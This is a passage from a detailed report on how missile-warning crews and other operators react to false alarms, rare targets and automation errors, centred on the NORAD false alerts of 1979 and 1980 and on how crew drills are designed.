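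Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and found that the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But almost everyone in the survey had experienced a very high rate, which would make an effect hard to detect. The rate averaged about 87% across the participants' counties, and about 30% of the survey data came from counties where every warning had been false.

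The tornado evidence therefore favours a real but moderate cry-wolf effect. It gives little support to the idea that people stop responding altogether.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine and Israel

Air-raid warnings are a harder test because they are frequent and responding to them disrupts people's lives. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly at first, but by July their response was much weaker.

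The researchers considered two harmless explanations for the decline, and neither accounted for it. People might have been sheltering nearer to where they were, but changes in the phones' altitude also showed less movement underground. People might instead have been relying on indoor rooms away from outside walls, but the decline was almost identical among those who were away from home or travelling throughout the alert.

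Van Dijcke and colleagues found that people's response to alerts declined at a similar rate in places where recent alerts had been more accurate and places where they had been less accurate, so false alarms did not explain the decline. The response fell faster where people had spent more time under alert, which looks more like exhaustion than learned disbelief. Training that shows people an alarm is accurate may persuade those who doubt it, but it does nothing for those who are tired of responding.

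Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated that the public's response prevented casualties equal to 35% to 45% of those observed, and that a further 8% to 15% of observed casualties could have been avoided if the early response had lasted. These figures depend on a model linking movement to casualties. The decline in response was also partly reversible. On days when the government had issued a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence, the response was about 50% stronger than for similar alerts on other days. People 275 kilometres farther from the front line responded about half as strongly.

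Reports from 2026 suggest that the fatigue has lasted. In Kharkiv, close to the Russian border, only a few people in the street react to sirens, according to bb.lv's *In Ukraine, mobile alerts are rarely used* (2026). Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) describes some people rushing to shelters and others ignoring the sirens. Many exhausted families now shelter in a hallway or bathroom, which is less safe, according to Save the Children's *Children anxious, fearful after 4000 hours of air raid alarms*. This weaker response may be more common now than it was in the 2022 phone data.

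Compliance in Israel was much higher during the war with Iran in 2026. In Myers-JDC-Brookdale's *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public during Operation "Roaring Lion"* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people in late March, 82% said they always or usually went to a protected space when the sirens sounded. Among those with a protected room in their apartment or on their floor, 93% did. These figures are self-reported and probably too high, and they cover a few weeks of one operation, not four years of war. Even so, having a shelter nearby makes it much easier to keep responding.

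In The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens*, an Israeli military official said that the military had shrunk its warning areas to keep the public's trust, and that a nearby hit made people more careful. Israelis seem fairly forgiving of individual mistakes. In October 2024, after a year of almost daily missile alerts, the country's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) surveyed 1,043 people shortly afterwards and found that most remained motivated to follow earthquake alerts. Respondents were more tolerant of false missile alerts than of false earthquake alerts.

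### Why some people keep responding

The ability to check an alarm may explain much of the difference between these groups. Controllers watch the same aircraft that the computer tracks. When an alert is false, they can often see that two aircraft really were converging, and they may know that one was about to turn. Such an alert is unnecessary but understandable, so it gives them little reason to doubt the next one. Someone who hears a siren and sees nothing can't judge the alarm this way.

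A false alarm caused by broken equipment is harder to excuse. In Carnation, a small town below a large dam in Washington State, sirens repeatedly gave false warnings of a dam failure. The town declared a state of emergency in August 2023 after the warning system's sixth failure, and Nautilus reports that the false alarms left residents with lasting stress and anxiety.

The burden of responding also matters. A controller can deal with an alert in seconds, whereas a Ukrainian family may have to spend hours in a cold basement. Laboratory experiments tend not to capture this difference, since responding usually means pressing a key.

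Missile warning crews are closer to air traffic controllers than to civilians under attack, because they can examine the track, call the sensor site and often learn what set off the alarm. Hart and Goldwater found a cause for every routine conference they studied. Crews that receive such explanations should be less prone to the cry-wolf effect. Their disadvantage is that they have never seen an attack on North America, whereas controllers see real conflicts regularly.

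### Quiet watches and rare targets

Some of the earliest research on operators' trust in silence began with a wartime radar problem. The Royal Air Force was concerned that airborne radar operators searching for submarines missed more of them as a patrol went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple laboratory version of the task, which he described in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. A few times in each half-hour it made a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and 28% by the end of two hours. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

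Most of the loss came within the first hour, which is much shorter than a normal shift. Volunteers did not show the usual decline when Mackworth told them after each signal whether they had caught it. A warning crew rarely gets such quick feedback and may never learn that it missed a faint launch.

Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether people become worse at seeing events or more reluctant to report them. McCarley, who worked on the alarm experiment with Dixon, returned to this question with Yusuke Yamani in 2021. They found that people became less sensitive to events, required more evidence before responding, and had more moments when they were not paying attention at all. Rest breaks may help with lapses of attention, but a supervisor who wants operators to report weaker evidence has to tell them to do so.

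Mackworth's task was duller than most real work. Operators at Buckley now see missiles even on an uneventful shift, so the vigilance decrement is probably less of a threat to them than to a radar operator over an empty sea. They are more exposed to a related problem, in which people miss one kind of target because it is rare, even when they are busy.

Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated this rare-target effect in 2005, using a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. At the lowest rate, they often gave up before they had searched long enough to find a tool.

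Critics wondered whether these errors were just accidental key presses. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared in their version of the task. Wolfe's group found that correction helped much less with harder images. A crew with 60 seconds to report has little time to correct an answer anyway.

The effect also occurs among experts. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's usual work over several months, so cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read only those 100 images, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%.

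This result is a problem for drill designers, because an exercise in which half the scenarios are attacks will make a crew look much better than it would be on an ordinary night. Launches were about as rare among Misawa's alerts as tools were in Wolfe's hardest condition, and attacks are far rarer.

### When the computer is usually right

People in the rare-target experiments searched without help, but computers do most of the searching for warning crews, which creates a different risk. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this risk in 1993 with 24 volunteers on a simple flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer detected and fixed engine faults. They had to step in whenever the computer missed a fault.

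For some volunteers, the computer caught a constant share of the faults. For others, its performance switched between good and poor every ten minutes. Volunteers with the constant computer noticed about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with about 82% for those with the changing one. When other volunteers had nothing to do except monitor the engines, they caught nearly all the missed faults even when the computer's performance was constant.

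Complacency in this experiment therefore depended both on having other work to do and on the computer behaving predictably. A warning crew has other work at the most important moments, because an unusual event brings telephone calls and checklists as well as data. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010 and concluded that experts were also susceptible to complacency and that simple practice did not overcome it. Deliberately exposing people to computer failures has worked better in experiments.

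Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared two forms of automation bias: errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the computer gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows the computer's wrong instruction. In their 1999 experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, and half of them had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them what to do. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the computer might not be.

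Students who had the computer responded to 59% of the events it missed, while those without it responded to 97%. Students who had the computer also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them showed the correct readings.

Professional training did not prevent these mistakes. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. A warning officer could likewise tell a conference, sincerely but wrongly, that another source supports the display.

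A second person may add little protection against these errors. In a 2000 study by Skitka and her colleagues, two-person crews made about as many as people working alone.

Experience can help people resist wrong advice from a computer. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with advice from what they believed was an AI system, some of it deliberately wrong. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the advice was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced also did worse with wrong advice, but were still right about 46% of the time.

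### Whether complacency is a fault

Calling an operator complacent implies that they should have checked the computer more often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that most experiments had not shown this. People have limited attention, and someone who constantly checks a reliable computer neglects other work, so even a sensible operator will miss some failures.

Suppose a gauge occasionally gives a wrong reading for five minutes at a time, and the operator's other duties justify checking it only every 20 minutes. An operator who keeps to that schedule will miss three out of four failures. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, this operator is not complacent. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator ought to check the gauge, and then show that the operator checked it less often.

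In experiments with alarms that sometimes missed faults, people whose alarm was least reliable put more effort into checking, as a sensible operator would. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*. An operator may have several reasons for failing to react when the computer is silent, and training that assumes laziness will not address the other reasons.

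The argument works less well for errors of commission. Skitka's students had little to gain by ignoring gauges they knew were right. Manzey and his colleagues later found that some people who followed a computer's wrong diagnosis had already opened all the data that contradicted it. They had looked at the data but not used it, so a better checking schedule would not have helped them.

How much checking is sensible depends on the harm a missed failure would do and on how often failures occur. In missile warning, operators feel the effort of checking on every shift but will probably never experience that harm, and even a long run without failures leaves the true failure rate uncertain. They may therefore settle on a level of checking that fits their own experience but is far too low given the harm a missed failure could do to the country. Moray and Inagaki are right that it is unfair to blame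 operators for this. Commanders should set the amount of checking themselves and judge crews by whether they do that much.

### Distrusting the alarm and trusting the silence

A warning system with a low alarm threshold misses few launches but gives many false alarms. Its crews learn, correctly, that most alarms are false and that silence usually means there has been no launch. As a result, they may be slow to act on a real alarm and may also stop looking for launches the computer has missed.

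Dixon's experiment offers some hope that these habits counteract each other, since the students who had frequent false alarms also kept checking during silence. It would be unwise to count on this, because those students knew that half of the trials contained a real failure and saw the right answer after every one. A warning crew sees false alarms every day but hears about a missed launch only if somebody else reports it, so it gets almost no evidence that silence can be wrong.

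Crews may also trust one part of the system too much while trusting another too little. Around 1980, harmless events set off the sensors far more often than failing equipment produced false data, so an officer could reasonably learn to doubt the detections and believe the computers that counted and displayed them. This would have helped the officer question a detection caused by sunlight on a cloud, but it would have been poor preparation for June 1980, when the displays were wrong even though the sensors were working correctly.

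Telling crews in general to trust the system more, or less, is therefore likely to do some harm. More trust would speed up the response to a real alarm, but it would also discourage checks during silence and make crews more likely to believe a false display. In 2003, US Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified. More scepticism would encourage checking but could make crews slower to report a real attack. Instructors need to train crews separately in responding to alarms (compliance) and in responding to silence (reliance). A drill that begins with an alarm tests only compliance. To test reliance, a drill has to include a launch that the computer misses but that shows up in the raw data or is mentioned in a telephone call from a radar site.

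## Procedures for warning data that may be false

A crew that has learned to doubt its alarms or trust its computer will bring that habit to the next questionable warning. A fixed procedure requires everyone to run the same checks, whether or not they believe the warning. The US command posts had such a procedure by November 1979, and over the next seven months they faced four false attack warnings that originated in NORAD's computers.

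### From the first display to the all-clear

No public manual lists the steps in exactly this order, but the way the posts handled those incidents suggests five.

1. Look at the raw sensor data. The duty officer compares the processed display with the direct feeds from satellites and radars, and checks that those sensors are working.
2. Ask the other command posts what they see.
3. Ask whether the pattern makes sense as an attack. A real one should show up on the satellites first, then on Pave Paws and last on the Arctic radars, so a display that skips the first stage, or whose numbers jump about, deserves suspicion.
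4. Report a confidence level. NORAD's commander says how confident he is that an attack is under way, and "none" is a possible answer.
5. Escalate to a higher conference, or close the incident.

Real launches go through the same steps. When the Soviet Union held its training launch in March 1980, the sensors correctly detected missiles, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers therefore escalated to a threat assessment conference. They closed it five minutes later, after establishing that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reports that he was on the line within a minute. Because the launch was real, checking for false data could not have ended the alarm,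 and the officers had to wait for a better estimate of where the missiles were going.

### The test attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass attack appeared on the live displays in Cheyenne Mountain, and NORAD's computers automatically sent it to other command centres. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began alerting people and checking whether it was real. In the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference. The papers that Odom (1979) passed to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* include Brown's explanation of the incident to Carter.

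Asking the other posts was little help at first. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that the same attack appeared simultaneously in Omaha and the Pentagon. The pattern of the attack was probably not much help either, because the data came from a test scenario. Wright writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that officers had practised responding to just this kind of attack.

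The raw sensor data showed that the warning was false. Brown reported that officials in Omaha and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than a minute and that NORAD began to notice them after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the display.

Accounts differ on how long the posts took to reach a conclusion. Brown wrote that they judged the threat spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data until NORAD "assessed confidence that no strategic attack was underway". A heading on the National Security Archive website also gives eight minutes, but states that NORAD concluded an "Attack Was Underway".

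The word "no" is almost certainly missing from the heading. The heading gives the same interval as the Historical Foundation, in nearly the same words. If NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way, the next step would have been a missile attack conference, and Brown told Carter that officials had judged one unnecessary. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD officers also told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning.

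The difference between six and eight minutes is harder to settle. The conference may have agreed the warning was false shortly before NORAD gave its formal assessment, as happened the following June. Either six or eight minutes would have been much of the time before a submarine missile landed.

Accounts also conflict over the bombers. Wright says that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered extra alert measures for nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but he was reporting to the President within two weeks and could check with the commands, so his version is more likely to be right. Both say that fighters took off and that the President's airborne command post took off without him. Brown said that the procedures for launching the fighters and the command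 post needed correcting.

NORAD's investigation did not confirm the usual explanation for the false alarm, that someone loaded the wrong tape. After four months, NORAD's commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger, told the Air Force's chief of staff that testers could not reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980) left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to GAO.

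### The faulty chip of 1980

The faulty chip in NORAD's message equipment first produced false warnings on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the display in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. The posts took no alert action, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

On 3 June the false data lasted much longer. Pavel Podvig, an arms-control researcher, reconstructed the night on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), using declassified documents. Many of the times come from *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper in the National Security Archive. The table uses Washington time, and some accounts differ by a minute or so.

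| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it shows 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared, and the crews apparently get the order to shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
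| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

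Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for rejecting the data, which match the first three steps of the procedure: the sensors were clear, the posts' screens disagreed, and the numbers followed no logical sequence. According to the Department of Defense, participants in the Pentagon conference at one point saw data indicating that 220 intercontinental missiles had already landed.

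NORAD was less help with the second step than it should have been. Its own display received data by a different route and never showed any false missiles, and its officers had no way to see what NORAD was sending to others. They could tell SAC that they saw no attack, but they couldn't explain why SAC's display showed one.

The posts took much longer to close the incident than to understand it. NORAD judged the data false at 02:40 but took another 14 minutes to report this formally. In the meantime, Pacific Command had launched its airborne command post only because a threat assessment conference had begun.

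The command posts did better when the fault came back on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the error. SAC again had its crews start their engines, but NORAD gave its formal answer three and a half minutes after the first false display, and the conference closed half a minute later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that this time the conference stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference. The posts had seen the fault three days earlier and now had an open telephone line between them.

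Doubts about a warning may reach decision-makers later than the missile count does. In his memoir, Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, says Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive, which quotes the passage, dates the calls to November 1979, but Podvig connects them with 3 June 1980. June looks more likely, because that day's false warning began shortly before 2:30 a.m. and the count rose from 200 to 2,020. Gates did blame an exercise tape, which belongs to the November incident, so he may have merged the two. If his account is roughly right, Brzezinski twice received a missile count without being told what the sensors showed.

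### When a sensor is wrong

Checking the raw sensor data was useful in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because the sensors were accurate and the errors came from the computers. This check is less useful when the sensor itself causes the error.

In October 1960 the new warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. According to a widely repeated account, a senior NORAD officer asked where Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. He was in New York, which made an attack very unlikely.

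In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook reflected sunlight for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Podvig cautions that the story is a bit more complicated. Petrov later said he had also distrusted the new satellite system and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Relying only on the number of missiles would have been dangerous, because an enemy might open an attack with a few missiles aimed at command centres.

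| Check | Thule, 1960 | NORAD, November 1979 | NORAD, June 1980 | Soviet Union, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Misleading | No attack | No attack | Satellites misleading, radars clear |
| Other command posts | – | Same false attack | Different numbers | – |
| Sense of the pattern | Khrushchev was in New York | Looked like a real attack | Random numbers | Only five missiles |

None of these checks alone would have exposed all four false alarms. Crews who have practised only on computer faults may learn that the raw data always show whether an alarm is real, which would leave them badly prepared for a false alarm like the one at Thule.

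### What changed after June 1980

SAC's new instruction to compare direct sensor data with NORAD's data before alerting its crews matched a wider rule. According to Pacific Command's annual history, published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs ordered commands on 12 and 27 June not to raise their alert level or move forces in response to computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. Under a similar rule in NORAD's July talking paper, SAC was to wait for direct sensor data or for a NORAD confidence level of, apparently, medium or high.

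This reversed SAC's earlier policy of alerting the crews first and checking afterwards. On 13 June, a day after the Joint Chiefs' first order, Brown was still telling Carter that bombers had to go on higher alert after any warning, however unlikely. He was mainly explaining what SAC had already done, but the two rules are hard to reconcile, and a duty officer who had heard both might well have hesitated.

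The Joint Staff seems to have seen the risk of confusion. In a memorandum on 14 June, an assistant secretary told Brown that the Joint Staff had held a conference call with the commands the day before to make sure they all understood the new procedures. The version declassified in 2025 still leaves out what those procedures were.

The new check should normally have taken very little time. According to the Department of Defense, the sensor readings were on the same boards as the computer's output, so an officer only had to look across. The delay would be longer if a direct feed had failed, which may be why the instruction applied only "under most conditions".

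Voice Tell was a secure telephone line kept open between NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. People at one centre could use it to override a false display at another. A fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980) describes it as an interim measure until the Pentagon finished reviewing the warning system. On an open line, the first person to speak confidently can sway everyone else, so each post should report what its own sensors show before anyone offers an opinion.

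NORAD also installed a display of the messages it was sending to the other posts, along with an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out. It stopped testing its lines with a blank attack message, in which a single faulty chip could change the zeros and report missiles that didn't exist. GAO adds that NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning message. This made it much harder for a machine to start an alert by itself, but it also meant that a real warning had to go through one more person before reaching those who needed it.

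The rules had to work for other faults as well, because NORAD was never completely sure that this one had caused the false warnings. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

Some evidence suggests that the changes worked. Bruce Blair, cited by the National Security Archive, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not set off alert measures. NORAD's figures also show no threat assessment conferences from 1981 to 1983, even though conferences on possible threats became more frequent. Without a count of computer failures in those years, it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the procedures rather than better equipment.

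### Error rules for overseas warning

By 2011, Strategic Command had written rules for what to do after a mistake. The rules Hayes quotes from SI 534-16 apply to the crews who warn troops and allies overseas, not to NORAD's warnings of an attack on North America.

The instruction names four errors. A mission failure is a valid report that an operator never releases. A false report covers an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release, and the crew must cancel it by data message and again in a voice conference. In a double release, one missile is reported under two track numbers and looks like two, so the crew cancels one track and confirms the other by voice. Mistyping means reporting the wrong kind of event, such as reporting a short-range missile as an event for the wider early-warning system. The crew must correct the report and explain the error in its daily summary.

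Cancelling a false report may not fully correct it, because some people who received the report could miss the cancellation. In the voice conference, the crew calls on each recipient in turn, says "Nothing Heard" if one does not answer, and moves on. Under the instruction, crews should expect silence from some users, especially during real events, because those users may be busy with something more urgent. Crews should keep trying to reach anyone who missed the cancellation.

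If the equipment is producing false reports, the crew has to stop them, and may shut off all outgoing data until the problem is fixed. Any real warning then has to go by telephone or through another site.

The most debatable rule lets a site commander, in a crisis or war, reduce the number of actions needed to send a missile report, such as button presses, from two to one.

The second press offers only limited protection. Hayes points out that it differs from a two-person rule because the same operator takes both actions. It can stop a slip of the hand, but an operator who has mistaken a refinery fire for a missile will press twice.

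The case for a single press is strongest during a large attack. If each second press takes one second, an operator reporting 100 missiles loses 100 seconds, when troops may have only a few minutes to reach shelter. An accidental report also does little harm then, because everybody is already under cover.

The case is much weaker on a tense day when nobody has fired anything. The operator saves one second on the first missile, but tired and nervous people make more slips, and anyone who receives a false report is more inclined to believe it. An accidental report is also most likely to spread into the central warning system just before the fighting starts, as Hayes fears.

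The instruction treats these two situations alike because both count as a crisis or war. A better rule would allow single-action release when launches arrive faster than operators can report them, and restore the second press when the rate falls. Site commanders can readily judge how busy their operators are, but they are less able to judge what a false report might set off in another command, so they should at least tell recipients when the safeguard is off.

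### Checklists and judgement

Hart and Goldwater thought the controllers had recognised the false data well, but noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards. They asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy might even plant false data to confuse crews before an attack.

They did not answer the question. NORAD's talking paper suggests that on 3 June NORAD shut off its data output to the other posts for about six minutes, from 02:43 to 02:49. The posts still had their direct feeds from the satellites and Pave Paws, so they would probably have seen any launches during those minutes. But NORAD would have had to telephone any confirmation from the Arctic radars to crews who had just spent a quarter of an hour discounting missiles on their screens, so they would probably have been slower to confirm a real attack.

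In a real attack, officers would be under so much pressure that they would need procedures worked out in advance. But Senators Hart and Goldwater doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every scenario, and asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following the list and using their judgement.

Podvig thinks the operators followed the checklist too readily in June 1980. They had direct sensor data showing no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. In his view, neither of the missile display conferences should have taken place, and there is no reasonable explanation for the threat assessment conference on 3 June. Hart and Goldwater had written that the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds much too generous.

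His objection to the higher conference is persuasive, because it began nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false and led to an aircraft being kept in the air for several hours. His objection to the lower one, a missile display conference, is weaker. Such conferences were routine, and this one let the posts discover that their screens disagreed. Skipping it would have meant rejecting an apparent mass attack without asking anyone else.

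Podvig also suggests that the checklist needed an option for an operator who distrusts the data but does not know what is wrong. This could be a standard report that the sensors are clear and the display is unexplained. The duty officer could then close the conference without first finding the fault or bringing in more senior people. Technicians would trace the bad data while the crew went back to watching the sensors, which would partly address the senators' worry about a real attack.

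Podvig warns that operators trained to consider that false data might be a cover for an attack may judge the evidence differently. Some would start to see an ordinary computer fault as a sign of war. Crews can guard against a hidden attack by continuing to watch the sensors, without treating the fault as evidence that one is coming.

### Whether the human safeguards were good enough

After the 1979 alarm, Brown told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. The failures of June 1980 weakened Brown's confidence in the computers, and he called the situation "very serious". He still trusted the people, and on 13 June he wrote that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

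In a November 1979 memorandum, later published by the National Security Archive, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the "complacency about handling them" disturbing. His complaint seems to have been about officials more than about the crews, who had checked the data quickly. He worried that each false alarm that ended well would make the next one seem routine to the people responsible for the system.

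Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, made a broader criticism in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. According to the Archive's summary, he argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape when the real problem was how they had designed parts of the command system. They were reluctant to learn from mistakes and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. Sagan also argued that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been more hostile. During a Soviet test, the sensors would have shown real launches, and the crews would have lost their best reason for dismissing the display.

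Officials replied that a false display was a very long way from a nuclear launch. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the machines had produced bad information but people had evaluated it correctly, so in a real sense "the total system worked properly". They denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. In the State Department memorandum *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct role in any decision to retaliate.

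That reply is convincing about June 1980. SAC's crews had started their engines, but many more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone launched a weapon. The reply does not justify Brown's promise about all false alerts. The posts had caught four false attack warnings generated by computers in seven months, but a system that failed half the time would still catch four in a row about once in 16 tries. Each time, the sensors were working and showed no attack, and the United States was not in a military confrontation with the Soviet Union.

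Officials learned some lessons from the false alerts. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, and the new rules for SAC dealt directly with what had gone wrong. But NORAD got the separate test computer it had already asked for only after a false warning of a mass attack, and Brown told Carter in July 1980 that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert.

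## Designing drills and scoring the crews

Members of a warning crew can spend their whole careers without seeing an attack on their country, so most of what they know about handling one comes from exercises. The exercise designer decides how often attacks happen, what goes wrong with the equipment, and what feedback the crew gets afterwards. These choices affect how the crew treats an alarm on an ordinary night.

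### RAND's simulated radar station

The US Air Force's first large training programme for crews of this kind grew out of research on how organisations behave. In 1951 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, set up a Systems Research Laboratory in Santa Monica, California. Marzocco's internal history, *The Story of SDD* (1956), describes how the laboratory's staff built a copy of an air-defence centre near Tacoma, Washington, with parts of three early-warning stations. IBM machines computed the tracks of imaginary aircraft for mock radar scopes. The crew also received flight plans and reports from the other stations.

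The first crew, in 1952, consisted of 28 college students. Changes the researchers made while teaching the students seemed to produce outstanding performance, although improving training had not been their aim. Early the next year an Air Force crew worked eight hours a day for about five weeks while the researchers made the problems steadily harder. According to Marzocco, the crew learned to cope with problems that would have been impossible without the training. Two more runs followed in 1954.

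*Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) explains that the researchers reported each crew's results back to it because they expected a visible gap between actual and desired performance to make people look for better ways of working. The crews learned to separate important information from unimportant and to take shortcuts in processing it, and they came to handle several times as much traffic as before. Chapman, one of the laboratory's psychologists, credited the improvement to realistic practice and knowledge of results.

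The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. Neither Chapman nor Marzocco describes an untrained comparison crew. Chapman reports that each experiment used about forty men and lasted six weeks, while Marzocco reports that the first crew had 28 people and worked for four months, and that the last run took two weeks. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical study, adds that the psychologists had to intervene constantly in the simulation they were observing, so their attention may account for some of the improvement. Still, a severalfold gain is large, and it appeared with both students and airmen.

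RAND also measured how much traffic a crew could handle, which is different from how well it judges a doubtful warning. A crew that takes shortcuts has learned what to ignore, which helps when most tracks are airliners but is dangerous if an attack resembles something the crew usually ignores.

The laboratory's training principles became the basis of the Air Force's System Training Program, according to *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*. In the field version, a machine read tracks from film and put them on a station's real radar scopes during a two-hour problem. Staff used scripts to imitate telephone calls from other sites, and the whole team heard its results immediately afterwards. The equipment failed its first field test in 1954 and passed a second one a year later. By 1956 each air division that had the programme received two new problems a month, written for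 its needs. Fresh problems are worth the expense because a crew that has seen a scenario before may remember the answer.

### Today's simulators and the Army contest

*12th Space Warning Squadron* (Honnick, 2022) says the simulator for radar crews at Thule, Greenland, covers every possible scenario, "from faulty circuits to multiple launch detections". No designer can promise that. Few instructors, for example, would have thought to simulate echoes from the moon, which a radar at the same base picked up in 1960. In the session shown in *12th Space Warning Squadron Training Simulator B-roll* (Bunn and Honnick, 2022), a facilitator runs simulated launches while one officer and one enlisted operator practise verifying and reporting them.

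Satellite crews at Buckley train on a larger scale. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Studious SBIRS* describes a mock command centre, built on the Air Force's Standardized Space Trainer platform, that can hold several crews of 26 operators at once. Instructors load scenarios that test how well trainees monitor both missile launches and satellite health. Training operators together lets an instructor see whether one operator catches another's mistake, which a single-operator drill cannot show.

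The Army's Best Missile Warning Crew competition used simulated alerts based on real past events, with false data mixed in. In the year Stars and Stripes visited Misawa, 16 crews from Japan, South Korea, Germany and Qatar competed, and a crew from Osan Air Base in South Korea won. Real events contain awkward details that a scriptwriter would not invent. But drill designers have no past nuclear missile attack to copy, and an experienced operator may recognise a famous launch.

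The military has not published what share of the events in these exercises is real, or how instructors score them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the exercises correct a crew's bad habits or strengthen them.

### How many of the events should be real

About 1 in 100 of Misawa's alerts was a launch. At that rate, a drill would need 1,000 alerts, at least a week's worth, to include 10 launches. Designers therefore have to make launches more common in drills, and crews then adapt their threshold to the drill.

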